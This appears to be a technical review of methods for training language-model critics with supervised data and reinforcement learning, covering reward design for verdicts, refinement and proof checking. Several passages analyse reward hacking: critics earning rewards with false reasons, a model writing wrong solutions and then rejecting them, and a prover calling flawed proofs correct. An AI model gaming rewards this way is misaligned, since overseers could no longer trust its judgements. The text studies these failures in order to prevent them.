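The team began with 452,000 problems and obtained 665,000 pairs of a problem and a submission, with half the submissions correct. About 342,000 critiques (51%) passed step 4. The pass rate was 92% on GSM8K but only 27% on olympiad problems, so the filter shifted the data towards easy problems. After balancing correct and incorrect submissions, 170,000 training examples remained. Some of their labels are wrong because a model had also computed the answers. When people checked 100 of those answers, only about 85% were right.

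| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after SCRIT | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting incorrect solutions | 39.7 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Correcting a balanced mix | 57.7 | 62.1 | 65.7 |
| Correcting Qwen's own solutions | 61.7 | 62.9 | 65.8 |
| Locating the first error (F1) | 37.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |

The first three rows give the percentage of corrections that reach the right answer, but a critic can also reach it by solving the problem from scratch. Nearly two-thirds of the gain on the balanced mix comes from one of its eight tests, a set of science and mathematics questions on which the score rose from 42.1 to 64.7. Scores on three of the other tests fell slightly.

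Locating the first error is better evidence of judgement. The critic had to name the step that people had marked as the first error, or one next to it, and correct it. The critic's F1 score also depends on how many correct solutions it accepts. SCRIT raised this score by 7 points on average, but by less than 1 point on solutions from PRM800K. Qwen still scored well below o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024.

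Almost all of this gain depended on the reference. When Qwen critiqued the same submissions without a reference, the error-location score after training was only 38.7, because Qwen often approved wrong solutions and then learned from those approvals. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), a paper on training models to act in several steps, similarly finds that giving the critique writer privileged information about the task matters more than detailed prompting.

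Tang and colleagues also had Qwen insert an error into a correct solution and then critique the result. Training on these critiques lowered the average correction score from 53.0 to 49.0. Most of the inserted errors were simple, repetitive arithmetic slips or mixed-up variables, so the critic got little practice with subtler mistakes.

Smaller experiments with 10,000 examples tested other parts of the method. The error-location score was 40.2 with the filter in step 4 and 37.2 without it, which is slightly worse than with no training. The score was 41.0 when three-quarters of the submissions were incorrect and 38.1 when three-quarters were correct. Which model wrote the submissions made little difference. Repeating the whole procedure with the improved critic produced further gains over three rounds.

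### Critique Fine-Tuning

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) used the same objective mainly to make models better at solving problems. They took 50,000 questions with unverified answers from educational websites and had GPT-4o critique the answers. GPT-4o judged 56% of them correct. They then trained several 7-billion-parameter models on the critiques and tested them on ordinary problems, with no submission to judge. The table shows the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics tests after different kinds of training.

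| Text the model learned to write | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.8 |
| The original answers | 35.1 |
| Answers that GPT-4o approved | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 57.1 |

Critiques are longer than answers, so a model trained on them sees more of the teacher's text. To control for this, the team trained a model on critiques about as long as ordinary answers, and it still scored 55.2. On two other base models, training on critiques beat training on the best imitation data by 3.5 and 10.4 points.

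A follow-up paper, *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2025), used critiques of solutions to only one problem. In the problem, the pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area times the cube of the wind speed. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds, and the solver has to find the speed that gives 32 pounds on 4 square feet. Ten models wrote ten solutions each, and seven stronger models critiqued every solution. After filtering, 600 critiques remained.

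Training on critiques of solutions to a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on six tests from 27.3 to 42.2. Training on 600 correct solutions to the same problem lowered the average to 22.9, and reinforcement learning on that problem raised it to 40.2 but used many times more compute. Critiques of solutions from a mixture of ten models worked better than critiques of solutions from one model, which gave an average of about 38.

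Six hundred critiques of one sail problem can't contain much mathematics, so the training probably draws out abilities the model already has. The smaller gains on other models fit this explanation. Llama 3.2 3B improved only from 17.5 to 21.7, and the team reports mixed results on models already strong at reasoning. The base score may also be too low, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 32.2 before training in a more careful evaluation.

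Neither paper measured how often the trained models judged other people's work correctly. A model trained on the sail problem could learn all 600 verdicts by memorising which final answers its teachers accepted.

The closest test in *Critique Fine-Tuning* had the trained model check its own solutions and try again if it found an error. On competition problems, at the same sampling temperature, it scored 78.8% by answering directly, 77.9% with a separate checking step and 77.2% when it solved and checked in one pass. The checks missed some errors and flagged some correct solutions as wrong. One problem asked how many ways a bowl can be paired with a glass, given four bowls and four glasses in matching colours. The answer is 4 × 4 = 16, but the model approved a solution that answered 1 and rejected one that answered 16. The scores also depend on how well the model revises, so they don't measure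 its accuracy as a judge, but they are evidence against assuming that a model that solves problems better after training on critiques is also a reliable critic.

### Training against invented errors

A tutor model trained mostly on solutions with mistakes may invent mistakes in correct work. To counter this, *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* includes a rule against invented errors in the prompt and adds 3,769 examples of correct solutions to the supervised training data, each with a short reply that confirms the work and offers a next step. In testing, GPT-5 checks every reply for factual mistakes, including invented details, and the team rates the teaching quality of only those that pass.

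After supervised training comes *direct preference optimisation*, which trains on pairs of replies to the same conversation. If r⁺ is the better reply, r⁻ the worse one, p the model's current probability and p₀ its probability before this stage, the main part of the loss is

L = −w log σ(β[log(p(r⁺)/p₀(r⁺)) − log(p(r⁻)/p₀(r⁻))]),

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β controls how strongly the loss responds to a difference, and w is the weight of the pair. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. GPT-5 wrote the better replies, and GPT-4.1 spoiled them in one respect at a time, such as factual accuracy or failing to identify the mistake.

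In one example, a student makes an algebra mistake and calculates a petrol tank's capacity as 64 gallons instead of 32. The better reply asks which side of the equation gets the 96. One worse reply confirms the 64, and another only praises the student's "clever approach". All 29,390 original pairs start from an incorrect solution, so they penalise a tutor for approving wrong work but never for criticising correct work.

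The table gives the percentage of replies that passed the factual check, before and after the preference stage.

| Model and input | Incorrect work, before | Incorrect work, after | Correct work, before | Correct work, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, conversation only | 21.5 | 42.2 | 69.1 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, with verdict and reference | 39.7 | 42.6 | 78.1 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, with verdict and reference | 75.6 | 70.6 | 92.5 | 63.2 |

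The pass rate on incorrect work rose in seven of the nine combinations of model and input, while the pass rate on correct work fell in eight. The one-sided pairs would explain this pattern, although the team did not test balanced pairs. In one conversation, a student correctly calculates that Tommy raises $221 by selling brownies and cheesecake. Before the preference stage, GPT-4.1 nano's reply was just "Well done" and the offer of a summary. After that stage, its reply was a question about whether "23 slices of cheesecake" meant 23 × $4 or 4 × 23, which are equal.

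The factual check counts every kind of factual mistake, so these figures aren't false-alarm rates. Adding another 20,000 pairs, made by changing numbers in good replies, raised the best Qwen model's score to 57% on incorrect work and 82% on correct work. That model receives the verdict and the reference solution in its input, so its score measures how well it uses a verdict it is given rather than its ability to reach one.

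### What a critic inherits from its teacher

Teacher models make mistakes, and models trained on their critiques learn some of them. *Critique Fine-Tuning* reports inaccuracies in about 20% of 50 GPT-4o critiques that were inspected. In one example, a submission gives the roots of (43/5)x² + 5x + 28/5 as (−5 ± i√4191)/86, and GPT-4o approves it after introducing an unexplained factor of √19.67 to make the numbers agree. The correct roots are (−25 ± i√4191)/86. The paper's own correction is also wrong, because it accepts a mistake in an earlier line of the submission and ends with 5i√213 instead of i√4191.

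The paper on the sail problem includes a similar case as an example of its training data. The submission correctly finds that the cube of the wind speed is 2048, but gives the cube root as 12 instead of about 12.7. The teacher's critique checks this by putting 12 back into the formula, but gives 1728 × 4/256 as 32 when it is 27. It therefore misses the error and labels the solution completely correct. A critic trained on such examples can learn to write checks that always confirm the answer.

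A critic won't necessarily learn to repeat its teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher gives the wrong verdict on a fraction ε of submissions, and the critic cannot predict which ones. The critic minimizes its loss on the verdict by giving the right verdict a probability of 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, the right verdict gets a probability of 0.8, so the critic would still choose it every time if it always took the more probable verdict. But if the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern, such as approving any solution that ends with a confident check, the critic can learn the pattern and repeat it.

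This may be one reason a trained critic can outperform a model like its teacher. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to judge machine-learning proposals, using about 11,000 critiques written by a Gemini model. The trained model reached 62.4% accuracy, compared with 54.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro without training on the task.

However, a small critic can't always use everything in a good teacher's critiques. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter critic to advise larger models on coding tasks. With detailed critiques from the teacher, one coding model solved 40.6% of the tasks, compared with 26.8% when the teacher gave only general guidance. But the small critic did better when trained on general guidance alone, probably because it was too weak to work out concrete fixes itself. Guidance can also be too vague, as in *RefCritic* (2025), where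 the supervised critics evaluated solutions well but often gave advice that barely helped the solver.

### Filtering critiques by successful correction

Developers often keep a critique only if it leads to a correct solution. This filter removes some critiques that explain the error incorrectly, even when they identify the right step. Tang and colleagues describe a handshake problem in which the critic flagged the same step as the human annotators but misunderstood the mistake. Its correction gave 22 handshakes instead of 12, so the filter would reject the critique.

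SCRIT's filter can still pass critiques that give false reasons. Suppose a critic wrongly blames step 2 of the space-station solution, then solves the rest of the problem again and gets 15 kitchens. The correction is right, but the critique puts the error in the wrong place and gives a false reason for it. The filter can't detect this because Qwen reads only the problem and the correction at that stage, not the critique or the submission.

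SCRIT also relies on Qwen's judgement of the correction instead of comparing its final answer with the known one. Some of Qwen's critiques approve every step and then reject the final answer because it differs from the reference. A correction that merely copies the right answer would pass a comparison of answers, but judging the whole correction may reveal that the answer doesn't follow from the steps. However, Qwen makes this judgement without a reference, and it tends to approve wrong solutions when it doesn't have one.

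Another kind of filter gives the critique to a solver and checks the solver's revision. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (2024) has the solver revise each solution ten times and keeps the critique if more than 30% of the revisions are correct. The threshold is there because a solver can ignore a bad critique and find the answer by itself. If the solver succeeds 20% of the time without help, a useless critique has an 89% chance of at least one correct revision in ten independent attempts, but only a 12% chance of more than three. If the solver succeeds half the time without help, a useless critique has an 83% chance of passing the 30% threshold. The filter is therefore weakest on problems that are easy for the solver.

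Comparing revisions made with and without critiques would help show what the critiques contribute. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that sampling several revisions without critiques and choosing the best seemed to work better than using the same amount of computation for critiques.

A detailed critique can also pass because it gives the solver the answer. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote detailed critiques in *Steer, Don't Solve*, there were 23 tasks out of 50 in which more than 30% of the lines in the submitted code came directly from the critique. In such cases, the solver's success shows that the critic could write working code, but it doesn't test the critic's explanation of the original bug.

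Crowdworkers who checked samples of critiques from the ten-revision filter judged only 1.2% of the examples low quality. However, they may have missed false reasons, which often accompanied correct verdicts in FindTheFlaws.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique only if the revision is correct and also requires the critique to be relevant and useful as guidance. A revision can be correct even when the critique had nothing to do with the improvement. The added check should remove vague or irrelevant critiques, but one that points to the right step for a false reason could still pass. Comparing that reason with an expert's account of the error would be a more direct test, but it would require the human labels that methods such as SCRIT are meant to avoid.

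## Reinforcement learning for critics

With reinforcement learning, a critic can become better than the critiques in any fixed set of examples, but only at what the reward measures.

### The verdict reward

The simplest reward depends only on the verdict: 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not. Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of the space-station solution, which has the label "incorrect":

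- Two reject it because step 6 gives the number of kitchens in one cylinder as the total for the station.
- Three reject it for a false reason, such as a mistake in the multiplication in step 2.
- Three approve it.

All five rejections get a reward of 1. Most developers then use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares critiques of the same submission with each other. If Rᵢ is the reward of critique i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, the critique's *advantage* is

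Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ.

Training makes critiques with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Here μ = 0.625 and σ ≈ 0.48, so each rejection has an advantage of +0.77 and each approval has an advantage of −1.29. A rejection's advantage is the same whatever reason it gives. If all eight critiques had given the same verdict, every advantage would be zero and the critic would learn nothing from the group.

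Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* that a critic rewarded for correct verdicts can earn the reward half the time by guessing, whereas a solver seldom reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Their method has a model write several solutions to a problem (the first-order rollout), then several critiques of a solution (the second-order rollout).

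Most of the training solutions were wrong, which again encouraged the critic to reject. When the team drew these solutions at random, a 7-billion-parameter model judged 74.9% of solutions correctly on a balanced test. Increasing the reward for the rarer label raised this to 77.4%, and keeping one correct and one incorrect solution per problem raised it to 78.6%.

Developers can also tilt the critic on purpose. Let a be the reward for approving a correct submission and b the reward for rejecting an incorrect one. A critic that gives the submission a probability q of being correct expects qa from approving it and (1 − q)b from rejecting it, so approval pays better when

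q > b/(a + b).

With equal rewards, the threshold is 50%. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, it is 57%, and with the values reversed, it is 43%. The team tried both settings, and the critic changed in the direction the formula predicts. The higher threshold made its approvals more reliable but led it to reject more correct solutions.

Training went badly wrong when the model kept writing new solutions but was updated only on its critiques. It apparently began writing wrong solutions and calling all of them incorrect, which easily earns the verdict reward. Using a fixed set of solutions prevented this. Training the same model to both solve and critique worked better still, with 78.6% of verdicts correct, compared with 73.8% for critique training on fixed solutions.

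### Refinement rewards

A *refinement reward* gives the critic credit when a solver that reads its critique produces a correct revision. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this reward in CTRL, a method for training critics for code. The reward is 1 if the revised program passes every unit test and 0 otherwise. The solver stays fixed while the critic is trained.

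Training starts with supervised examples. The software runs each program and gives the critique writer a hint, such as the error message and the failed test. The hint is left out of the training example, much as SCRIT removes the reference solution. The next stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO on 18,820 programming problems. The team first tried an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict each critique's reward, but the predictions were too noisy and training was unstable.

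The critic and the solver both started from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The table shows percentages of problems in CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, after one critique and one revision. The last column combines the accuracy of the verdicts on correct and incorrect programs.

| Critic | Solved | Wrong program fixed | Working program broken | Verdict F1 |
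|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | – | – | – |
| Before training | 8.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 61.2 |
| After supervised training | 8.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 68.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.8 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 69.1 |

Supervised training improved the verdicts but not the final programs, because the solver broke almost as many working programs as it fixed. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the verdicts but made the advice much more useful. With three rounds of critique and revision, the solver reached 15.2%.

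Training the critic did not help on every benchmark. When GPT-4o was the solver, the trained critic raised its score on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, GPT-4o solved 33.4% with the trained critic and 35.4% with the untrained one. The trained critic also recommended larger rewrites. With Qwen as the solver, 16.6% of the revised programs on LiveCodeBench ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of the originals.

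*RefCritic* combines the two rewards for mathematics:

R = R_v + λR_r.

R_v is the verdict reward. R_r is the share of eight revisions that reach the right answer, but it counts only if the critic rejected an incorrect solution. The weight λ sets how much the revisions matter.

Consider the eight critiques of the space-station solution again, with λ = 1. Suppose the solver revises correctly seven times out of eight after reading an accurate critique of step 6, and four times out of eight after reading a false reason, because it can often solve the problem anyway. The rewards are then 1.875 for the two accurate critiques, 1.5 for the three with false reasons and 0 for the three approvals. The advantages are about +1.04, +0.58 and −1.27. The accurate critiques now get more credit, but training still encourages the false reasons. This difference in credit shrinks as the solver gets better at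 solving the problem on its own.

RefCritic tested how much each reward contributed. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model served as both solver and critic, and the measure was how often the solver was right after one critique and revision. The problems came from two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, and from a set of olympiad problems.

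| Training of the critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Supervised | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Then verdict reward | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Then more of the verdict reward | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Or, instead, both rewards | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows, since both critics had the same amount of training. The refinement reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points, but the verdict reward had already produced most of the improvement. For a stronger critic that started from a reasoning model, adding the refinement reward raised the AIME 2025 score from 55.1 to 56.3 but slightly lowered the other two scores.

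Rewarding only the verdict also improves the critic's advice, because checking the work properly is the more dependable way to earn the reward across many submissions. A critic can earn the reward on one submission with a false reason, but if it habitually invents errors, it will lose the reward on correct submissions. The Qwen critic's output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 during reinforcement learning, which fits this explanation. The stronger critic also got better at locating errors, with its average F1 on ProcessBench rising from 68.8 to 77.1, although its training included no step labels.

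### Timid and aggressive critics

A refinement reward can also bias the verdict. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained critics on GSM8K problems with three versions of it:

- *Correct revision*: 1 if the solver's final answer is right.
- *Improvement*: the correctness of the final answer minus that of the original, so 1, 0 or −1.
- *Correction*: 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 otherwise.

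With the first two rewards, the critics called for too few changes, and the solver left most wrong answers alone. With the correction reward, they called for too many. The solver fixed more wrong answers, but the critics did not learn to keep it from changing right ones. In each case, the critic got better at judging either correct or incorrect solutions and worse at judging the other kind.

A short calculation shows why this can happen. Let q be the probability that the submission is correct. Assume that the solver keeps its answer when the critic approves it. When the critic rejects it, the solver keeps a right answer with probability k and fixes a wrong one with probability f. Under the correct-revision reward, approving earns q on average, and rejecting earns qk + (1 − q)f. Approval pays better when

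q > f/(1 − k + f).

If k = 0.7 and f = 0.2, the threshold is 0.4, so the critic gets a higher expected reward by approving a submission that is only 45% likely to be right. The improvement reward subtracts the same amount from both options, so its threshold is the same. The correction reward gives only 0.2 for keeping a right answer, which raises the threshold to 0.77. The critic then gets a higher expected reward by rejecting a submission that is 70% likely to be right.

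Xi and colleagues therefore train in two stages. The first uses only the verdict reward. The second maximises

R_r + β₁R_v − β₂D,

where R_r is the correct-revision reward, R_v is the verdict reward with a weight β₁ of 0.2, and D measures how far the critic's output probabilities have moved from those of the first-stage critic. The last two terms are there to stop the critic from losing its judgement while it learns to give useful advice.

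The next table shows results on MATH, a set of competition problems, for Qwen models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. "Solved" is the percentage of right answers after one critique and revision.

| Critic | 3B, solved | 3B, verdict accuracy | 7B, solved | 7B, verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | – | 45.7 | – |
| Supervised training | 44.2 | 66.5 | 51.8 | 67.6 |
| CTRL | 46.1 | 69.3 | 53.9 | 71.4 |
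| Critique-RL | 48.6 | 82.8 | 58.4 | 85.2 |

The smaller solver got 63.1% of the problems wrong on its first attempt, so a program that always answered "incorrect" would have had a verdict accuracy of 63.1%. The supervised critic was barely better than that, and CTRL's refinement reward added little. Critique-RL's gain of 16 points over supervised training is much stronger evidence of improvement.

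The two-stage order accounts for only part of the gain. Verdict accuracy was still 79.7% when the team skipped the first stage and trained with the combined reward from the start, and 78.7% when they used only the first stage. Most of the improvement therefore comes from rewarding the verdict at all. Dropping the verdict reward and the distance term from the second stage lowered accuracy to 77.7% on MATH, and from 69.9% to 61.6% on a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

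Wrong verdicts still reduced the number of problems solved. When an answer key showed the solver which of its solutions were wrong, and the critic only gave advice, the smaller model solved 53.3% of the MATH problems instead of 48.6%. The verdict labels in all these experiments came from final answers, so a critic lost the reward if it objected to a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

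### Rewarding the right step

A more direct remedy, used in *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), is to withhold the reward unless the critic names the right step. The critic checks each step in turn, stops at the first one it considers wrong, and gives that step's number, or −1 if it finds no error. The reward is 1 if this number matches the label and 0 otherwise.

Under this rule, only the two critiques that place the error in step 6 of the space-station solution get the reward. They get an advantage of +1.73, and the other six, including the three with false reasons, get −0.58. Guessing is also less likely to succeed, because a solution with six steps has seven possible labels and a random choice is right one time in seven.

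The critic first learns from about 4,500 critiques generated with Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen judged each step of a solution, then either checked the step in a different way or looked for faults in its first judgement. The team kept a solution only if all the second judgements matched the human labels, and merged the two rounds into one critique. The resulting data contains 4,100 incorrect steps. The first judgement had missed the error in 565 of them, about 14%, and these examples train the critic to correct its earlier judgements.

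For reinforcement learning, the team used either 40,700 human-labelled solutions from PRM800K or 14,200 solutions with Monte Carlo labels. The Monte Carlo rule is stricter than accepting a single successful continuation. An incorrect solution qualifies only if more than half the continuations succeed from every step before the error and none succeeds from the error onwards. This requirement removes many doubtful labels but favours errors that are hard for the solver to recover from.

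| 7-billion-parameter model | Average F1 on six sets of solutions |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, before training | 34.1 |
| After supervised training | 54.1 |
| After reinforcement learning, Monte Carlo labels | 63.5 |
| After reinforcement learning, human labels | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, no critic training | 63.4 |

F1 here combines accuracy in identifying the first error with accuracy in accepting correct solutions. The human labels gave the best result, but there were almost three times as many of them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label quality. In the last row, a model of the same size that had learned to reason at length on other tasks did as well as the critic trained on automatic labels.

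A critic can identify the right step number but give a false reason, as the paper's opening example shows. The problem asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. A solution calls the first integer x, writes the sum as 4x + 12 = y², and states that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The paper presents this last step as the error, and the trained critic rejects it, falsely arguing that y only has to be even.

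The statement is true. Since x is even, y²/4 = x + 3 is odd, so y/2 is odd, and both y − 2 and y + 2 are multiples of 4. The smallest sum is 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, which gives y = 6 and makes the two numbers 4 and 8. The solution doesn't justify its statement properly, so a strict marker could object to the step. But the critic's objection is wrong, and a reward based on the step number would give the critic full credit for it.

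Yang and colleagues also found that a 7-billion-parameter solver got 74.0% of a set of MATH problems right alone, 77.2% with DeepCritic's feedback, and 80.0% with feedback from the DeepSeek model. But the DeepSeek model often continued past the first error and wrote out the correct answer, even though it was prompted to stop there. Training a critic with a refinement reward would encourage this. RefCritic's developers removed critiques that risked giving away the solution from their supervised data, but the reward has no such check.

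### Less noise in the reward

The paper on second-order rollout treats the refinement reward as a way to estimate whether a critique's reasoning is sound. In the basic version of the method, a right verdict earns 0.7. The denoised version adds a second amount. If k of n revisions are correct, it is

- 0.1 × k/n when the critic has approved the submission, and
- 0.7 × k/n when the critic has rejected it.

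The team used n = 1 to save computation, which gives these totals:

| Submission | Verdict | Answer after revision | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Right | 1.4 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Wrong | 0.7 |
| Correct | Correct | Right | 0.8 |
| Correct | Incorrect | Right | 0.7 |
| Correct | Incorrect | Wrong | 0 |
| Incorrect | Correct | Wrong | 0 |

For an incorrect submission, a critique that leads the solver to a right answer now receives twice the reward of one that only gets the verdict right. In tests on MATH problems, this improved both the model's verdicts and its own solutions. The reward is still a rough estimate of how useful a critique is, because the solver can sometimes succeed without useful advice.

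The fourth row shows a weakness in the reward. A critic that raises a false alarm still earns 0.7 if the solver ends up with the right answer, almost as much as it would earn for approving the submission. RefCritic's formula avoids this by counting revisions only after a correct rejection. Yang and colleagues report that overall verdict accuracy rose, so the effect can't have been overwhelming, but false alarms could still have increased.

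### CriticGPT and its successor

Before these automatic rewards, OpenAI trained a critic using people's ratings of whole critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes this critic, CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review Python code. In one example, a program should open only files inside the folder "/safedir", and it checks this by testing whether the file's path starts with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that files in another folder whose name starts the same way would also pass.

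The training had four steps:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They were supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractors rated several critiques of the altered code. They recorded whether each critique caught the inserted bug, whether it left out serious problems, whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, and how helpful it was overall.
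3. A second model, the *reward model*, learned to predict the overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Inserting bugs made the ratings more reliable because each contractor knew of at least one real fault in the code. When people rated critiques of unaltered code, they agreed with each other less, and critics trained on those ratings were worse. Unlike a reward based only on the verdict, a rating also covers the explanation. But a person may not notice that an obscure claim is false, and style also affects ratings.

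Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself. McAleese and colleagues estimated that matching CriticGPT's rate of catching bugs without its special training would take about 30 times as much pre-training compute. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example, but they did not always know the libraries involved. The team thinks one could surely find people who would do better.

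Longer critiques caught more bugs but also invented more. The team made this trade-off adjustable. For each program, the software sampled 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model score + b × number of passages criticised.

A larger b selects longer critiques, which report more real bugs and more false ones. People working with the critic got a better balance between the two than either did alone. The software filled in the review form with CriticGPT's comments, and contractors kept, edited or deleted them. These teams caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and included fewer invented ones. The contractors often deleted comments but seldom added any, which suggests that they mainly filtered the critic's output.

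OpenAI's later paper *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that CriticGPT suited simpler tasks and was not fit for deployment. The paper's new reviewer, trained as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, can read the whole code base and run the program instead of seeing only the changed lines. Even without special training, this access helped GPT-5 find more serious problems with fewer false alarms, and training improved the results further.

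The new reviewer's developers also put precision, the share of comments that are right, ahead of finding every bug. They describe the value of a comment as

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F,

where P is the probability that the comment is right, S is what the fix saves, V is the cost of checking the comment, and F is the harm from a false alarm. Suppose a fix saves an hour, checking takes five minutes and a false alarm costs another ten. The comment is worth making if P is above about 21%. If the fix would save only one minute, the comment isn't worth making even when it is certainly right.

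Trębacz and colleagues caution that a critic used as a reward for training code-writing models needs the opposite balance from a deployed reviewer. It can be oversensitive because no person has to read its false alarms. It can also be given extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to infer what the programmer intended.

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. OpenAI's own programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This is evidence that the comments are useful, but it doesn't measure their accuracy, since people can act on a needless comment or ignore a correct one. OpenAI does not describe the reward used in training in its account.

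The reviewer and the code writer also use the same underlying model, so they could share blind spots. To check for this, the team compared how often the reviewer's comments led to code changes. They did so 46% of the time for code written entirely by Codex and 53% of the time for human code. The team considers the reviewer similarly effective on both. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found more of the bugs in human code.

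### DeepSeekMath-V2

A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key and no unit tests to run. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore started with expert marks. They collected 17,503 proof problems from mathematics competitions, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a generally sound one with small errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. The critic, which they call a verifier, writes an analysis and then a score. If s is the expert's score and s′ the critic's, the reward is

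R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that the output follows the required format. A critic that gives 0.5 to a worthless proof thus earns half the reward.

This is still a verdict reward, with three grades instead of two. The team found the same weakness as in the example of the eight critiques: a critic could give a flawed proof the right score while reporting faults that didn't exist. They had experts mark the critic's analyses as well, and trained a second grader, the *meta-verifier*, on those marks. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and assesses whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. The critic's reward then becomes

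R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_meta is the second grader's mark. Because the terms multiply, a critique with the right score and an invented fault can get nothing.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. But the quality figures come from the meta-verifier itself, so some of the gain may reflect its biases rather than fewer invented faults.

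The critic next served as the reward for training a model to write proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked this model to write a proof and assess it in one reply, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate critic easily found flaws. They changed the reward to

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × R_score × R_meta,

where s is now the critic's score for the proof, and the last two terms grade the model's assessment of its own work. A worthless proof presented as perfect earns 0. The same proof with an honest and accurate account of its faults earns 0.24, and a perfect proof correctly assessed earns 1. Honesty about a failure pays something, but never as much as a correct proof.

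As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for experts to find, so the team automated the labelling:

1. The critic writes many independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the second grader makes several assessments, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a valid fault, it gets 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

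Repeated analysis helps because a critic may detect a subtle error only occasionally. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of finding the error, 64 attempts would have about a 96% chance of finding it at least once. The critic would still miss an error it cannot detect at all. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced all human ones, and the team reports that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

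The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. Experts marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the critic's own grading. The model started by writing 64 proofs for each problem and checking each proof 64 times, then revised for up to 16 rounds. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified the real faults in its work. This is good evidence that the critic could tell complete proofs from incomplete ones, but it covers only two dozen problems and involved far more checking than a single verdict does.

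### Judging the work of coding agents

A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs commands, sometimes for hundreds of turns, and its submission is the record of the whole run. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to read such records, explain what happened and decide whether the agent had completed the task.

For supervised training, GPT-5.5 compared a successful and a failed attempt at the same task and described what made the difference. Hu and Chong adapted these comparisons into 10,390 critiques of single runs. Reinforcement learning then used about ten times as many runs, half of them successful, with no written critiques. The reward was +1 if the verdict matched the unit test results and −1 otherwise. Rewards of 1 and 0 would have the same effect, because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the same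 advantages in both cases.

Accuracy on 43,445 new runs rose from 57% before training to 66% after supervised training and 78% after reinforcement learning. But 66% of those runs were successful, so a program that approved everything would also score 66%. It is more informative to measure separately how often the model approves failed runs and how often it rejects successful ones.

| Critic | Accuracy | Failed runs approved | Successful runs rejected |
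|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 66% | 100% | 0% |
| After supervised training | 66% | 38% | 33% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 36% | 15% |

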